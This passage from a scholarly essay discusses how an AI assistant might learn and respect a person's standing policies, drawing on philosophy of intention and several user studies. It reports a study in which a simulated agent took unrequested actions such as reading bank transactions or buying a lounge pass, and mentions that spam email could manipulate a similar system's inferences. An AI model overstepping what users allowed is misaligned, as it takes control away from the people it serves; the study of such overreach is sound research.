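A critic could accept that some policies last for decades but deny that this is any reason to respect them. Daniel has ignored his own tiredness for thirty years, Millgram's professor could have kept his rule about outlandish rumours until it killed him, and a craving can last as long as either. If persistence gave an attitude authority, the HabitLab users' settled habit of choosing no intervention would have had more authority than the resolutions they made when they installed the extension.

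The critic is right that a policy's stability is not in itself a reason to follow it. Stability is useful because it saves deliberation and lets other people, and an assistant, rely on the policy. These benefits justify keeping a policy that is roughly right, but they are a poor reason to keep one that does harm or has lost its purpose.

The objection also affects how developers should judge a policy-tracking assistant. Suppose it reminded the nurse of her rule every time she wavered and never mentioned a reason to change it. Her policy would look firmer each month, partly because of the assistant. If developers treated lasting policies as a sign of success, they would reward the assistant for making people rigid. A better test would be whether she still supports the policy when she reconsiders it with good information and without pressure from the assistant.

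The assistant therefore has to reopen the question sometimes, but this needn't be a burden. HabitLab's users took a median of 1.55 seconds to answer its question about difficulty. In an experiment with 1,108 users, those asked on a quarter of their visits were about 22 per cent less likely to quit at any given time than those asked on every visit. The nurse's policy would need review much less often. The assistant could ask every few months, or when her daughter changes school, on a day when the hospital isn't offering her a shift.

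## Whether an assistant can observe a person's policies

Ruth typed out her rule about her inbox, so her assistant can look it up. The nurse's view of how much her evenings should count may exist only in how she thinks when the hospital calls. An assistant that tracks policies needs to know about both, but it can learn the nurse's view only from what she says and does.

### The traces a policy leaves

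People leave evidence of their policies in several places. Some of it shows a rule of action, such as "no mail after ten", and some shows how much weight they give to a reason.

| Trace | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | "I don't do Thursdays" or "Overtime matters less to me than my evenings" | A rule or a weight, depending on the wording |
| Saved instruction or memory | "No inbox after ten" | Usually a rule. If the assistant wrote the note, it shows only how the assistant understood her |
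| Calendar | Swimming every Saturday at nine | A plan. It shows a weight only if she keeps the slot when something better turns up |
| Blocker | The mail app locks at ten | A rule, and her expectation that she will want to break it |
| Permission setting | "Ask before spending money" | A rule for the assistant, or a question she has left open |
| Correction | She moves the boiler engineer from Thursday to Monday | A choice in one case, with several possible reasons |
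| Explanation | "Not Thursday, my daughter's home. Unless the rent's due." | A weight, and a condition for suspending it |

Explanations are the most informative, but people have little reason to volunteer them. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, watched 14 people plan long-term goals with ChatGPT, with its memory turned off so that it had only what they typed to work from. The researchers offered prompt templates. One had a space for the person's current status and goal, and another had a space for a preference or consideration for the plan to take into account. Neither had a space for how much one goal should count against another, which the nurse's assistant has to know on Thursday. Participants often found the resulting plans generic.

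On Bratman's account, the policies that determine where a person stands are about what to treat as a reason, but an assistant can most easily collect rules of action. It might therefore enforce the rules that reveal least about where the person stands. For example, if someone avoids work mail only on doctor's orders, an assistant could follow that rule exactly and still have a misleading profile of the person.

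The worry is partly right, but rules and weights are not so separate in practice. Ruth meant her rule to stop a midnight desire from deciding the matter, so the assistant can learn something about her weights from it too. It can also learn from exceptions. Suppose the nurse has a rule against extra Thursday shifts, and she refuses one that pays +8 but accepts one that pays +16, when working either would mean losing an evening worth 6 to her. If she gives the evening its full weight, the weight she gives to pay must be less than 6/8 = 0.75 and more than 6/16 = 0.375. The assistant can therefore learn roughly how she balances the two from one exception, provided that it wasn't a lapse.

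An assistant can follow a rule in the cases it plainly covers without knowing the reason for it. It needs the reason to extend the rule to a case the person didn't mention, or to decide whether an exception would fit the rule's purpose.

### Rules that leave the decision open

Software already lets people set standing rules for what an AI agent may do without asking. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people use them. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves, and others decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. Another 35 first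 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

These 35 people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so only 26 rules settled anything in advance. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 133 times out of 199. Yan had also asked them beforehand about examples of the same actions. In 56 cases, the assistant requested approval for an excessive action that the participant had earlier answered "never" to, and the participant approved it in 24 of them. People with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who decided on each action individually.

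Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. The same data partly support another explanation. Participants had judged two examples in each category, and their two answers differed in 66 of the 140 cases. "Ask" became the rule in 53 of those. Someone who would pay for a ride to the airport but not for a lounge pass has no general rule about spending. They may well have a settled view of what is worth paying for, but the form gave them no way to record it.

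That can't be the whole explanation, because in 22 other cases the participant answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, and only 11 of these led to the matching rule. The simulated day also put no real money or private data at stake, so participants may have approved things more casually than they would in real life. Still, an assistant should take "ask" as a sign that the person hasn't decided, and should put little trust in a "never" given in answer to a hypothetical question.

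### Turning corrections into written policies

Corrections come from actual cases, so the person doesn't have to imagine what they would want. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns corrections into policies. The system helps someone organise a university seminar series by emailing speakers, tracking replies and assigning dates. It starts with six general policies that the researchers wrote, such as when to stop chasing a speaker who doesn't reply. If a speaker raises something that no policy covers, it stops and asks the organiser. In the researchers' main example, a professor asks to give her talk by video call and the organiser types that Zoom is allowed. The system adds this to its policies and would apply it if a student speaker asked the same thing.

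Ten people used DoubleAgents with simulated speakers on two consecutive days. Between the sessions, their average rating of how well its policies and email templates matched their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12 out of seven. Two organisers also used it for three real events, and had to keep changing the policies as unexpected situations arose. In separate tests on 100 scenarios, a model given the current policies and some examples correctly judged whether a message needed the organiser's attention 93 per cent of the time. Choosing which existing policies applied was less reliable, and the best version got an F1 score of 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing a relevant policy and adding an irrelevant one.

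DoubleAgents is good at recording what a person decided, but it can lose the reason. The system also summarises the organiser's edits, and the prompt for that step includes the instruction "Do not infer motives." This is a sensible precaution against invented motives, but the summary then shows what changed and not why. In another example from Long and colleagues, the organiser wants a speaker to come in person because the audience may be large, but the policy the paper gives for such a case is only that remote participation is not preferred. An assistant that applied this policy to a reading group of six would follow the organiser's words when the reason behind them no longer held.

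The organiser's policy, in the sense relevant to identification, is presumably to give a full room more weight than a speaker's convenience. A system could preserve that policy with little effort by recording the person's reason when they give one and asking for it when they don't.

### Ten evenings and three policies

If a person hasn't stated a policy, an assistant can only infer one from their behaviour. Suppose Idris, another nurse on the same ward, has told his assistant nothing about overtime. Over a month, the hospital offers him ten extra evening shifts. His son stays at his other parent's house on Fridays and Saturdays, so Idris gives up less by working then. Suppose also, generously, that the assistant knows how much Idris values the pay and the evening.

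| Evening | Pay | Evening lost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +8 | −6 | Declines |
| Friday | +8 | −1 | Accepts |
| Tuesday | +8 | −6 | Declines |
| Wednesday | +10 | −6 | Declines |
| Saturday | +12 | −2 | Accepts |
| Thursday | +8 | −6 | Declines |
| Friday | +8 | −1 | Accepts |
| Monday | +8 | −5 | Declines |
| Tuesday | +10 | −6 | Declines |
| Saturday | +12 | −2 | Accepts |

Idris may have a policy of counting pay at half weight and evenings with his son at full weight. The first Monday then comes to 4 − 6 = −2 and the first Friday to 4 − 1 = +3, and the policy also matches the other eight answers. Any weight on pay between about 0.17 and 0.6 gives the same ten answers.

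He may instead have a plain rule of action, to work extra only on Fridays and Saturdays. This also fits all ten evenings.

Or Idris may have been ill with exhaustion last year and adopted a policy of putting rest before money, which for him rules out all extra evening shifts. He keeps to it easily while his son is at home. On Fridays and Saturdays the house is empty and he can't stand it, so he says yes to the hospital and regrets it on the way to the ward. If so, he has broken his policy on four evenings out of ten.

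How well this last account fits depends on what the assistant assumes about lapses. Suppose that the weights and the weekend rule each predict any single answer with probability 0.95, so that each gives the whole log a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the assistant treats lapses as random, with a chance of 0.4 each evening, the policy of rest gives the log a probability of 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 0.0012. The log is then about 500 times more probable under each of the other two policies. But if the assistant assumes that Idris gives in 95 per cent of the time when the house is empty and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't, the policy of rest also gives the log a probability of 0.60, and all three policies fit equally well.

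More offers would help a little. If Idris accepted a Wednesday shift while his son was away at camp, the assistant could be fairly sure he had no rule about weekends. But he might have accepted because the evening was worth little to him or because the house was empty again. The assistant could describe every shift he took as either a good bargain or a defeat, and whether it should help him say yes next Saturday depends on which description is right.

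### Allowing for temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a version of this problem. A model that makes the usual assumption that people's errors are random may accurately predict the behavior of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit, and infer from it that the person values smoking.

Evans and colleagues modelled temptation using hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + *d*, where *d* is the delay in days. $100 today is then worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person prefers the $100. But $110 in 31 days is worth about 3.4 and $100 in 30 days about 3.2, so the person prefers the $110 until the thirtieth day arrives, then switches to the $100. Evans and colleagues distinguished a naive agent, who doesn't foresee such switches, from a sophisticated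 one, who does. Their simulated agents walk through a small town to find dinner. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, has similar preferences but takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

The researchers then gave their model three outings by the same agent, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the café visit only as noise. People make similar inferences. When Evans and colleagues showed 120 people routes like Alice's and Beth's, after evidence that the agent usually liked the café, they rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest.

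Idris's log has no evidence like Beth's detour. Muting the ward's number every Friday afternoon would be hard to explain if he thought Friday shifts were a good bargain. A blocker is good evidence for the same reason, because it takes effort to install and makes sense only if the person expects to be tempted. Without such evidence, the model's conclusion had barely better than even odds. Evans and colleagues also built in the assumption that an agent's real preference is the one it has before discounting takes effect. That is reasonable for doughnuts, but the model didn't learn it from the agent's behaviour.

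### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. They represent a person as a reward function, *R*, which scores every action in every situation and stands for the person's goals, and a planner, *p*, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both parts from it.

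For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. So Idris might have no goals at all. He might also be perfectly rational and want exactly what he does on each occasion, or he might want the opposite and choose the worst option every time. All three explanations fit the ten evenings. Observing ten thousand evenings would not rule any of them out, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows how the person would behave in every situation.

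Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, where the simplest pair of goals and planner is the one the shortest computer program can describe. The absurd pairs are among the shortest, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while a sensible pair has to spell out how people are biased. Reversing the sign of both the goals and the planner in the sensible pair gives another that is almost as short and produces the same behaviour, but in which the person wants the opposite. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because it depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language for the measurement, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what that means.

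They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which it can't get from observation alone. However long an assistant watches Idris, it also needs some view about which of his actions count as mistakes. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. The result therefore doesn't rule out an assistant learning someone's policies, just as it doesn't rule out friends learning them.

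Bratman's theory can supply a standard for what counts as a mistake for Idris, based on his own commitments about what to treat as a reason. To use this standard, the assistant must also assume that people are usually sincere and roughly right when they describe their commitments, because what they say is also behaviour that it has to interpret. That assumption can fail, but it is much weaker than a theory of how Idris ought to spend his Saturdays, and he can correct the assistant when it is wrong.

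### Watching and asking

Recent systems rely on the person's own account for practical reasons. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, which infers long-term goals from screenshots of someone's computer. Tempo uses a language model to identify operations, such as a search or a click, and organize them into a hierarchy. It groups operations into actions with a purpose, then into activities that recur over several days, and finally into "strivings", a psychologist's term for pursuits that people keep returning to. Before observation starts, users answer twelve questions on topics such as their roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities. Afterwards they can rewrite, merge, move or remove what Tempo has inferred, and it must respect those edits from then on.

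Fourteen people ran Tempo on their own laptops for a week and then rated the strivings it had inferred from −3 to +3. The average rating for accuracy was 1.25, and 80 per cent of the strivings scored at least 1. Two reduced versions, one without the twelve questionnaire answers and one without either the answers or the hierarchy, were about as accurate, with 79 per cent each. The answers made more difference to whether a striving reflected the person's priorities. Participants gave 87 per cent of strivings a positive rating on that question when the system had the answers, compared with 73 per cent when it did not, so the short questionnaire added information about priorities that the system had not got from a week of screenshots.

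One participant was developing a computer game. From the same week of data, the full version of Tempo inferred that he was establishing a professional identity outside his degree. The version without his answers inferred that he was building AI systems for interactive stories, and the simplest version inferred that he was refining how the game felt to play. All three could be true at once, as could the three accounts of Idris. Sapkota and colleagues say that more data or better models cannot always remove this ambiguity, so they give the person the final say.

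Strivings are also not policies. Tempo might learn that the nurse is pursuing both financial security and a close relationship with her daughter, without learning how much each should count when the hospital calls. The study lasted only a week, and its participants were already comfortable with AI tools. The results also leaned towards work, because people mostly use computers for work.

To find out what someone counts as a reason, a system can show them cases and discuss their judgements. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 21 people watch a simulated agent collect apples in a grid of orchards that belonged to different agents, and explain whether it was behaving respectfully. A language model then suggested which features they seemed to be relying on, along with others they might consider, and they replied. The system used the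 whole conversation to predict their judgements of new scenes. It got 68 per cent right (adjusted so that guessing gives 50 per cent), compared with 59 per cent for a version that collected explanations without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent.

Participants relied on 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of people used the same set. Most combined their features conditionally, so that one consideration mattered only if another was present. This is much closer to a policy about reasons than a list of goals is. The predictions were still wrong about a third of the time, though they came from GPT-3.5, which was already old. A method without conversation also worked in the car study, where a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's own judgements reached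 79 per cent accuracy. Thirty labelled cases are easy to collect in a laboratory, but the nurse may not receive 30 comparable offers in a year, so conversation is more realistic for her.

### What it costs in privacy

The evidence that would best distinguish Idris's three possible policies is very personal. It includes when his son is away, how he feels in an empty house, and what he tells his sister on Sunday. The hospital could use this information too. If it learned that he gives in when he is lonely, it could call him on Friday evenings.

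Tempo shows how much an assistant has to see to form even an approximate picture. Its users could pause recording or exclude applications, and a filter deleted screenshots containing sensitive details such as card numbers. The system stored the images on participants' own machines but used a Google model in the cloud to interpret them. Sapkota and colleagues warn that the resulting hierarchy may be more sensitive than any screenshot, because it combines weeks of behaviour with an interpretation of the person's motives. They recommend protecting it like a password. The hierarchy is also vulnerable to manipulation, since earlier research found that spam email could change what a similar system inferred about its user.

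Watching people also changes what they do. One of Tempo's participants worked harder than usual, another held back from distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. They may have been acting that week on the policies they would like to have. An assistant that took this behaviour as its baseline would later mistake their ordinary behaviour for lapses.

Asking usually intrudes much less on a person's privacy than monitoring them. If Idris says, "I'm not taking extra evenings this year, whatever I tell you on a Friday," the assistant learns more about his policy than it would from a month of logs, and less about the rest of his life. His statement is still sensitive because it reveals a weakness, but he chose to disclose it, and the assistant can store it without storing his messages.

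### When the profile becomes the policy

Asking has its own risk, because a question can suggest its answer. In the apple study, the system's suggestions led several participants to revise what they meant by respect. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and for some people it probably was. But the participants labelled the test scenes after the conversation, so the system may have predicted their judgements better partly because it had helped to form them, and not only because it had learned the participants' views.

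Something similar happened with Tempo. Several participants accepted its account of their strivings without looking at the evidence, because they found the account validating. Another said that Tempo "uses descriptors that I would never use to describe myself if asked", and that she ought to consider using them in future. When Tempo was wrong, some people couldn't say what the right goal was and wanted it to offer alternatives. Sapkota and colleagues mention the Barnum effect, the tendency to read a vague description of one's personality as uniquely accurate.

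Suppose the assistant writes in Idris's profile that he "values extra income at weekends". He glances at the entry and finds it plausible, since he does take weekend shifts. The assistant starts putting weekend offers at the top of his screen and leaving out weekday ones, and he takes more weekend shifts. Within three months there is plenty of evidence for the entry. If he has a policy of rest, it has had no chance to appear, because the assistant never asked him about it.

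People can adopt a policy that someone else put into words, just as a patient can adopt her doctor's advice, and it is still their own. So an assistant may suggest a wording. Idris would have adopted the suggested policy if he then used it in his own deliberation, gave up plans that conflicted with it and could say why.

Idris's answer is better evidence about him if the assistant asks an open question ("How do you want to handle extra shifts this spring?") before showing its own summary. If he sees the summary first, his agreement partly reflects how it was written. The profile should keep his own words, with the date and any reason he gave, and label the assistant's inferences separately. Tempo already stops the system from overwriting a label the user has edited, but that label then stays until the user goes back to it, however much their life has changed. Without a date beside his sentence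 about extra evenings, Idris's assistant could keep turning down shifts for him long after the year he meant.

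## Telling a change of mind from a lapse

If Idris's assistant keeps turning down shifts for him after his year is up, it may be acting on a view he no longer holds. Any assistant that weighs a person's earlier policies against what they want today runs this risk. An assistant that always follows the latest instruction avoids it, but then Ruth can't make a rule about her own midnight requests.

To do better than either, an assistant has to tell a revision from a lapse. A revision is a change of policy that the person makes and stands behind, and a lapse is an act against a policy they still hold. The two can look the same at midnight, because in both cases Ruth types that she wants her mail.

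### Ruled by an earlier self

Philosophers have asked whether people who carry out their own earlier decisions are already ruled by a past self. Nefsky and Tenenbaum give an example in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*. At breakfast you look at Taco Hut's menu and decide to have the avocado burrito, and at noon you order it without thinking about it again. Your earlier self seems to have made the choice for you. But if you reconsidered every decision before acting on it, you could never decide anything in advance.

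David Velleman proposes that a decision must give the later self a reason to follow through. Sarah Paul suggests the reason might be that people who drop decisions for no good reason collect evidence that their decisions don't hold, and gradually lose the ability to settle things in advance. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that you chose the burrito because it would be delicious, but on these accounts you now eat it partly to protect your powers of decision. They add that giving someone a new reason can be a way of coercing them, as when a robber makes you choose between your money and your life.

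They make a similar complaint about a requirement Bratman has defended, that someone who still thinks their grounds for a decision are good must either carry out the decision or change their mind about those grounds. Suppose your neighbour is determined to clean her whole house, and you scatter your dirty laundry on her floor and block the doors, so that she must wash it or give up her project. You have put her under rational pressure, and you have plainly manipulated her.

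Nefsky and Tenenbaum's own answer is that there is no puzzle, because the person who orders the burrito is the person who decided to have it. The case looks like manipulation only if we treat her breakfast self and her noon self as two agents. But if they were two agents, the breakfast self could only have advised or commanded the noon self, not decided for her. If you intended to do something and did it because you intended to, you acted autonomously (barring odd causal accidents), whether you formed the intention a second earlier or five hours earlier.

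This is convincing about lunch, but it depends on the intention lasting until noon. Nefsky and Tenenbaum accept that someone who has changed her mind and still acts on her earlier view is not acting autonomously. The assistant is also a separate agent, whereas the person at noon is the same one who formed the intention. If Ruth has given up her rule and the assistant keeps the inbox shut, neither of them is following through on a decision of their own. So the assistant can defend enforcing the rule on the grounds that it is Ruth's only while she still holds it.

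Ruth's behaviour may not show whether she still agrees with her rule. Nefsky and Tenenbaum contrast two ways of having fruit for dessert. You can decide on fruit in the afternoon and eat strawberries in the evening, or you can give away all your ice cream so that getting some would mean a trip across town. In the second case, you eat fruit because ice cream is now harder to get, and your earlier intention no longer guides you. Likewise, if Ruth reads no mail for six months because her inbox is locked, that is no evidence that she still agrees with the rule.

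### When a record can stand in for a decision

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, answers the puzzle by comparing a person's life to a team that divides up its thinking. People have limited time and information, so they deliberate when they are well placed to and rely on the result later. A decision then gives them what the philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason to disregard other reasons. When they act, they can rely on the memory of the decision alone, because it stands in for the conclusion they would reach by thinking the matter through again.

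It can do so only under four conditions:

1. The person was not irrational or giving in to temptation when they decided.
2. Their conditions for deliberating have not improved since.
3. They decided from the standpoint they have now, meaning their basic cares, concerns, values and preferences.
4. They could reasonably expect to reach the same conclusion if they deliberated now in conditions as good as those they had then.

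The last condition concerns what Ruth would conclude if she were as rested and clear-headed as when she made the rule, rather than in her actual state at midnight. On an ordinary night she meets all four conditions. On the night her colleague goes into hospital, she has new information, so the second condition fails, and a rested Ruth would probably open the inbox too.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that the conditions are too strict for a choice like what to have for lunch. At noon you usually know better than at breakfast what you would enjoy, and you often change your mind about food, yet you are perfectly autonomous if you just go and get the burrito. Thinking again on the way wouldn't be a mistake either, since you might otherwise just be humming a tune. They also object that Ferrero makes following your own decision something like taking expert advice.

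They allow that this does happen in odd cases. Someone in a park suddenly decides to take up Tai Chi, and then a stray baseball knocks her out. She wakes with no intention to sign up and no memory of having decided. If she later remembers only that she made the decision, and signs up for that reason, she is treating her earlier self as an adviser.

An assistant with a stored policy is always in this position, because it has a record of the decision and not the intention itself. So even if Ferrero's conditions are wrong about what makes an ordinary lunch one's own doing, they could still be a good guide to when someone else should rely on a record. Ferrero also holds that a person must stay alert to obvious signs that a past decision no longer holds, and that "I decided to" is not enough if somebody challenges it. Likewise, the assistant should not just tell Ruth "you told me not to". It should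 be able to tell her when she made the rule and what she said it was for.

### When to reopen the question

Ferrero gives conditions for when an earlier decision is good enough to rely on, but a person can't check them before every act. Bratman argued in 1992 that people rely instead on habits of reconsidering some things and not others, and that such a habit is reasonable if it serves the person well enough over the long run. The theatre-goer who buys the more expensive ticket without reconsidering is following such a habit, because a slightly better evening wouldn't be worth the effort.

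Even a small improvement to a policy can justify a review, because a mistake in a policy repeats. Suppose the nurse could gain 1 unit of benefit a month by better weighing pay against her evenings, and the time and worry of a proper review would offset 3 units. If the policy had only a month left, she should leave it alone, but over a year she would gain 12 units, and the review would be well worth doing. So a new fact too small to justify rethinking a Sunday flight may be a good reason to rethink a policy, though seldom while she is on the phone with the hospital.

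A good habit can still lead to the wrong choice in a particular case. Bratman borrows an objection that J. J. C. Smart made to utilitarians who follow general rules. Smart thought it superstitious to keep a promise made to a dying person on a desert island merely because keeping promises is generally useful, if breaking this one would do more good. Bratman concludes that people must reconsider a plan when it is obvious to them that they would do better to drop it, even allowing for the time and effort of rethinking, unless they have special reason to distrust their own judgement.

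Bratman allows designed planners to do without this exception, but an assistant that keeps Ruth's rules needs it. Even if never reopening a rule after ten at night gave the assistant's users the best results on average, that wouldn't give Ruth a reason to go without her mail while her colleague was in hospital.

Bratman's qualification matters as much as his exception, because Ruth has a special reason to distrust her judgement at midnight. She made the rule after noticing what her judgements at that hour were like. What seems obvious to her then should count if it would also seem obvious to her when rested. The news about her colleague passes this test, but the thought that she'll sleep better after a quick look does not, since she has had that thought on many nights and slept badly each time.

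### Changes that leave something standing

A person can revise one commitment to keep another. In Bratman's example, a law student moves from criminal law to tort law but keeps her plan to earn the degree. If new information gives her conclusive reason to move, staying in criminal law would be stubborn rather than self-governing. Bratman thinks something is lost when a person drops a lower-level plan they could have kept just as well, but the higher-level plan they keep still holds their activity together.

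Suppose the nurse has a rule against extra Thursday shifts because her daughter is home on Thursdays. In September the daughter joins a Thursday choir, and the nurse asks her assistant to accept a Thursday shift. If the assistant has stored only the rule, it will take this as a lapse. If it has also stored the weight she gives to time with her daughter, it can see that she is changing the rule because it no longer protects that time.

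Sartre's young man has no higher policy to settle his choice. Bratman imagines him deciding to stay with his mother, then reconsidering and deciding to join the Free French, although nothing has changed and he still can't compare the two. Each choice follows from something he values, so he governs himself at both times. Bratman calls this switch shuffling, and argues that it reduces the young man's self-governance over time because his earlier plan no longer guides his later action.

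His argument compares a person over time with people who act together. Someone who decides in the morning how to handle a question at an evening interview, and then follows that plan, coordinates with herself much as partners coordinate with each other. Her evening self acts on the morning plan, and her morning self relied on her doing so. The morning self can influence the evening self but not the reverse, yet the same is true of the generations who built a cathedral. So a person who shuffles coordinates poorly with himself.

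Nefsky and Tenenbaum doubt the comparison because a person who follows through usually keeps a single intention, whereas partners each have their own. In their example, a customer likes a red shirt and a blue one equally and tells the salesperson red, then blue, then red, then definitely blue. She is indecisive, but the same point of view, that the shirts are equally good, guides her throughout, even if she has lunch between two of the switches.

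Shuffling probably does not divide a person's standpoint, but it does have drawbacks, which can be far more serious for the young man than for the customer. His mother may have turned down other help when he promised to stay. But even if Bratman is right that shuffling leaves the young man less self-governed over time, his second decision is still his own and not a lapse. An assistant would be wrong to hold him to the first decision just because he can give no new reason for the change. If he switches four times in two weeks, though, the assistant can reasonably conclude that he has no settled policy yet, and check with him before canceling a train ticket that he can't buy again.

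### Weakness of will as revision

So far a lapse has meant an act against a policy the person still holds. That definition fits someone who opens the inbox knowing that she shouldn't. Philosophers call acting against one's judgement akrasia, and have traditionally treated it as the same thing as weakness of will. Holton disagrees in *Bibliography*, an annotated list of his work. He thinks weakness of will is revising one's intentions too readily, and that temptation tends to change what people judge to be best as well as what they want. At midnight Ruth may sincerely decide that the rule was silly. On the traditional view she isn't weak-willed, since she does what she now thinks best.

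According to Ginet's review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms in order to stand firm against inclinations they expect to have, together with a further intention not to give it up when those inclinations arrive. For Holton, weakness of will is an unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) notes that Holton condemns only revisions a person should not have made.

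Holton's account makes it harder to tell revision from lapse, because some weak-willed people really have revised. It helps to ask whether the old policy is still in place. If Ruth is following her rule again the next evening without having readopted it, she never gave it up, whatever she told herself at midnight. If she would have to make the rule again, she did abandon it, perhaps too readily. But an assistant responding to her at midnight doesn't have this evidence yet.

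According to Ginet, Holton and Bratman agree about most intentions, since both judge whether someone was reasonable to reconsider by the habits it is generally good to have. They differ over resolutions when no new information has come in. Holton thinks a general habit of not reconsidering in such cases is reasonable and supports sticking to the resolution. Bratman thinks the habit can't justify this in every case. His counterexample is a bet about drinking a toxin, in which the reason for intending to drink it is gone by the time one has to do it.

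Ginet suggests why that bet differs from an ordinary resolution. People who make an ordinary resolution already regard the change of mind they foresee as a mistake, so it makes sense for them to hope they won't reconsider. In the toxin case, they can foresee that the later change of mind will be correct.

Along with the rule, an assistant can usefully record which later requests the person foresaw and considered mistaken. Ruth's words "even if I ask" refer to requests she foresaw. She was thinking of restless nights, not of a colleague in hospital, so her words don't cover a request that comes from the hospital.

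A person's own description of what happened is limited evidence of whether they lapsed or changed their mind. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May report experiments on the everyday notion and conclude that Holton's earlier account was not quite right. People apply the term based on several factors, none of which defines it alone. If Ruth says at breakfast that she was weak last night, she may mean that she broke her rule, that she regrets what she did, or only that she slept badly.

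*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the further intention in Holton's account, the intention not to reconsider a resolution, is as open to temptation as the resolution itself. A user's stored instruction to an assistant doesn't weaken with her mood, which is a good reason to give one. But it also stays in force when she has changed her mind for good reasons, so the assistant needs a way to find that out.

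### A directive nobody can revise

The authority of an earlier decision is most open to doubt when the person can no longer think the question through. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had met. She enjoyed her days, although she seemed to read her mystery novels in no particular order. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, when her mind was sound, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she became demented. If she then caught pneumonia, the document would rule out antibiotics, even though they would cure her.

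Dworkin thinks respect for Margo's autonomy favours following the document. He distinguishes people's interest in pleasant experiences from their interest in living by their own convictions about what makes a life good. Autonomy protects the second interest, and Margo can no longer form or change such convictions. Under what he calls precedent autonomy, her earlier decision stays in force because nobody able to revoke it has done so.

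Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents may know little about what life with dementia will be like for them, and that they sign without the safeguards doctors apply to a patient's decision about present treatment. She added that many people don't think of their lives as a story whose ending must fit the rest, and that the patient has interests now that a healthy person years ago was badly placed to judge.

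Even if Margo is the same person who signed the document, that doesn't settle the dispute. She can't be following through on her intention, because she no longer has it. Other people would be acting on a record of it. Ferrero's third condition seems to favour Dresser, since Margo did not sign from the standpoint of the woman who now enjoys her days. But Ferrero adds in a footnote that a standpoint presumably belongs to an agent who extends over time, and is not the outlook of a moment. If the standpoint that counts is that of Margo's whole life, the document may still express it. Ferrero doesn't say how much a person can lose before the standpoint is no longer shared.

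Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between these two. She argued in 1999 that many patients can still value things long after they lose the ability to plan a life around them. If Margo still values something, rather than merely enjoying it, she has a present view that deserves respect and that Dworkin's argument leaves out.

For ordinary users, the limit of Dworkin's view matters most. He considers a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood transfusions, asks doctors to honor it even if he later begs for one, and then begs. Dworkin doesn't think respecting the man's autonomy requires them to ignore his plea. One explanation he considers is that a later decision by someone still capable of making it cancels the earlier one. Ruth is tired at midnight, but she is still capable of changing her rule. So even a strong defender of earlier decisions would not let her assistant keep enforcing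 the rule once she has really changed it.

Dresser's point about information also applies to ordinary policies. Someone who decides before having a child how much weight to give work afterwards is judging a life they haven't lived yet. An assistant should treat such a policy as more provisional than the nurse's, which she has acted on for years.

### Signs of a revision

Four signs follow from these arguments, and an assistant can look for them without reading anyone's diary.

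New information matters because an earlier decision can't take the place of a new one once the person has learned something relevant. The assistant can sometimes check the new information itself, for instance by seeing that the choir meets on Thursdays. But a person under temptation can always find some new fact, so the fact should be relevant to why they made the policy.

Timing matters because people's judgment is worse when they are close to what tempts them. If Ruth asks at breakfast to move her cut-off from ten to eleven, she gains nothing from the change for fourteen hours, so she has probably changed her mind. A request at midnight is weaker evidence of that, but it still counts, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when it gets in their way. Millgram's professor, for example, had no reason to doubt his policy about rumours until the rumours were about deportation.

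A revision also applies to future occasions. The wine drinker who asks for a second glass wants an exception only for tonight, whereas someone who has revised the policy wants next Friday to be different too and will usually accept changes that go with it, such as telling a spouse.

Being able to give reasons is the least reliable sign of a change of mind. A person who has thought about a policy can often say what was wrong with it, but Holton's point about judgement means that someone giving in can also produce reasons and believe them. And a person who shuffles between equal options has genuinely changed course without any reason. A better sign is whether the reason would still make sense to the person tomorrow.

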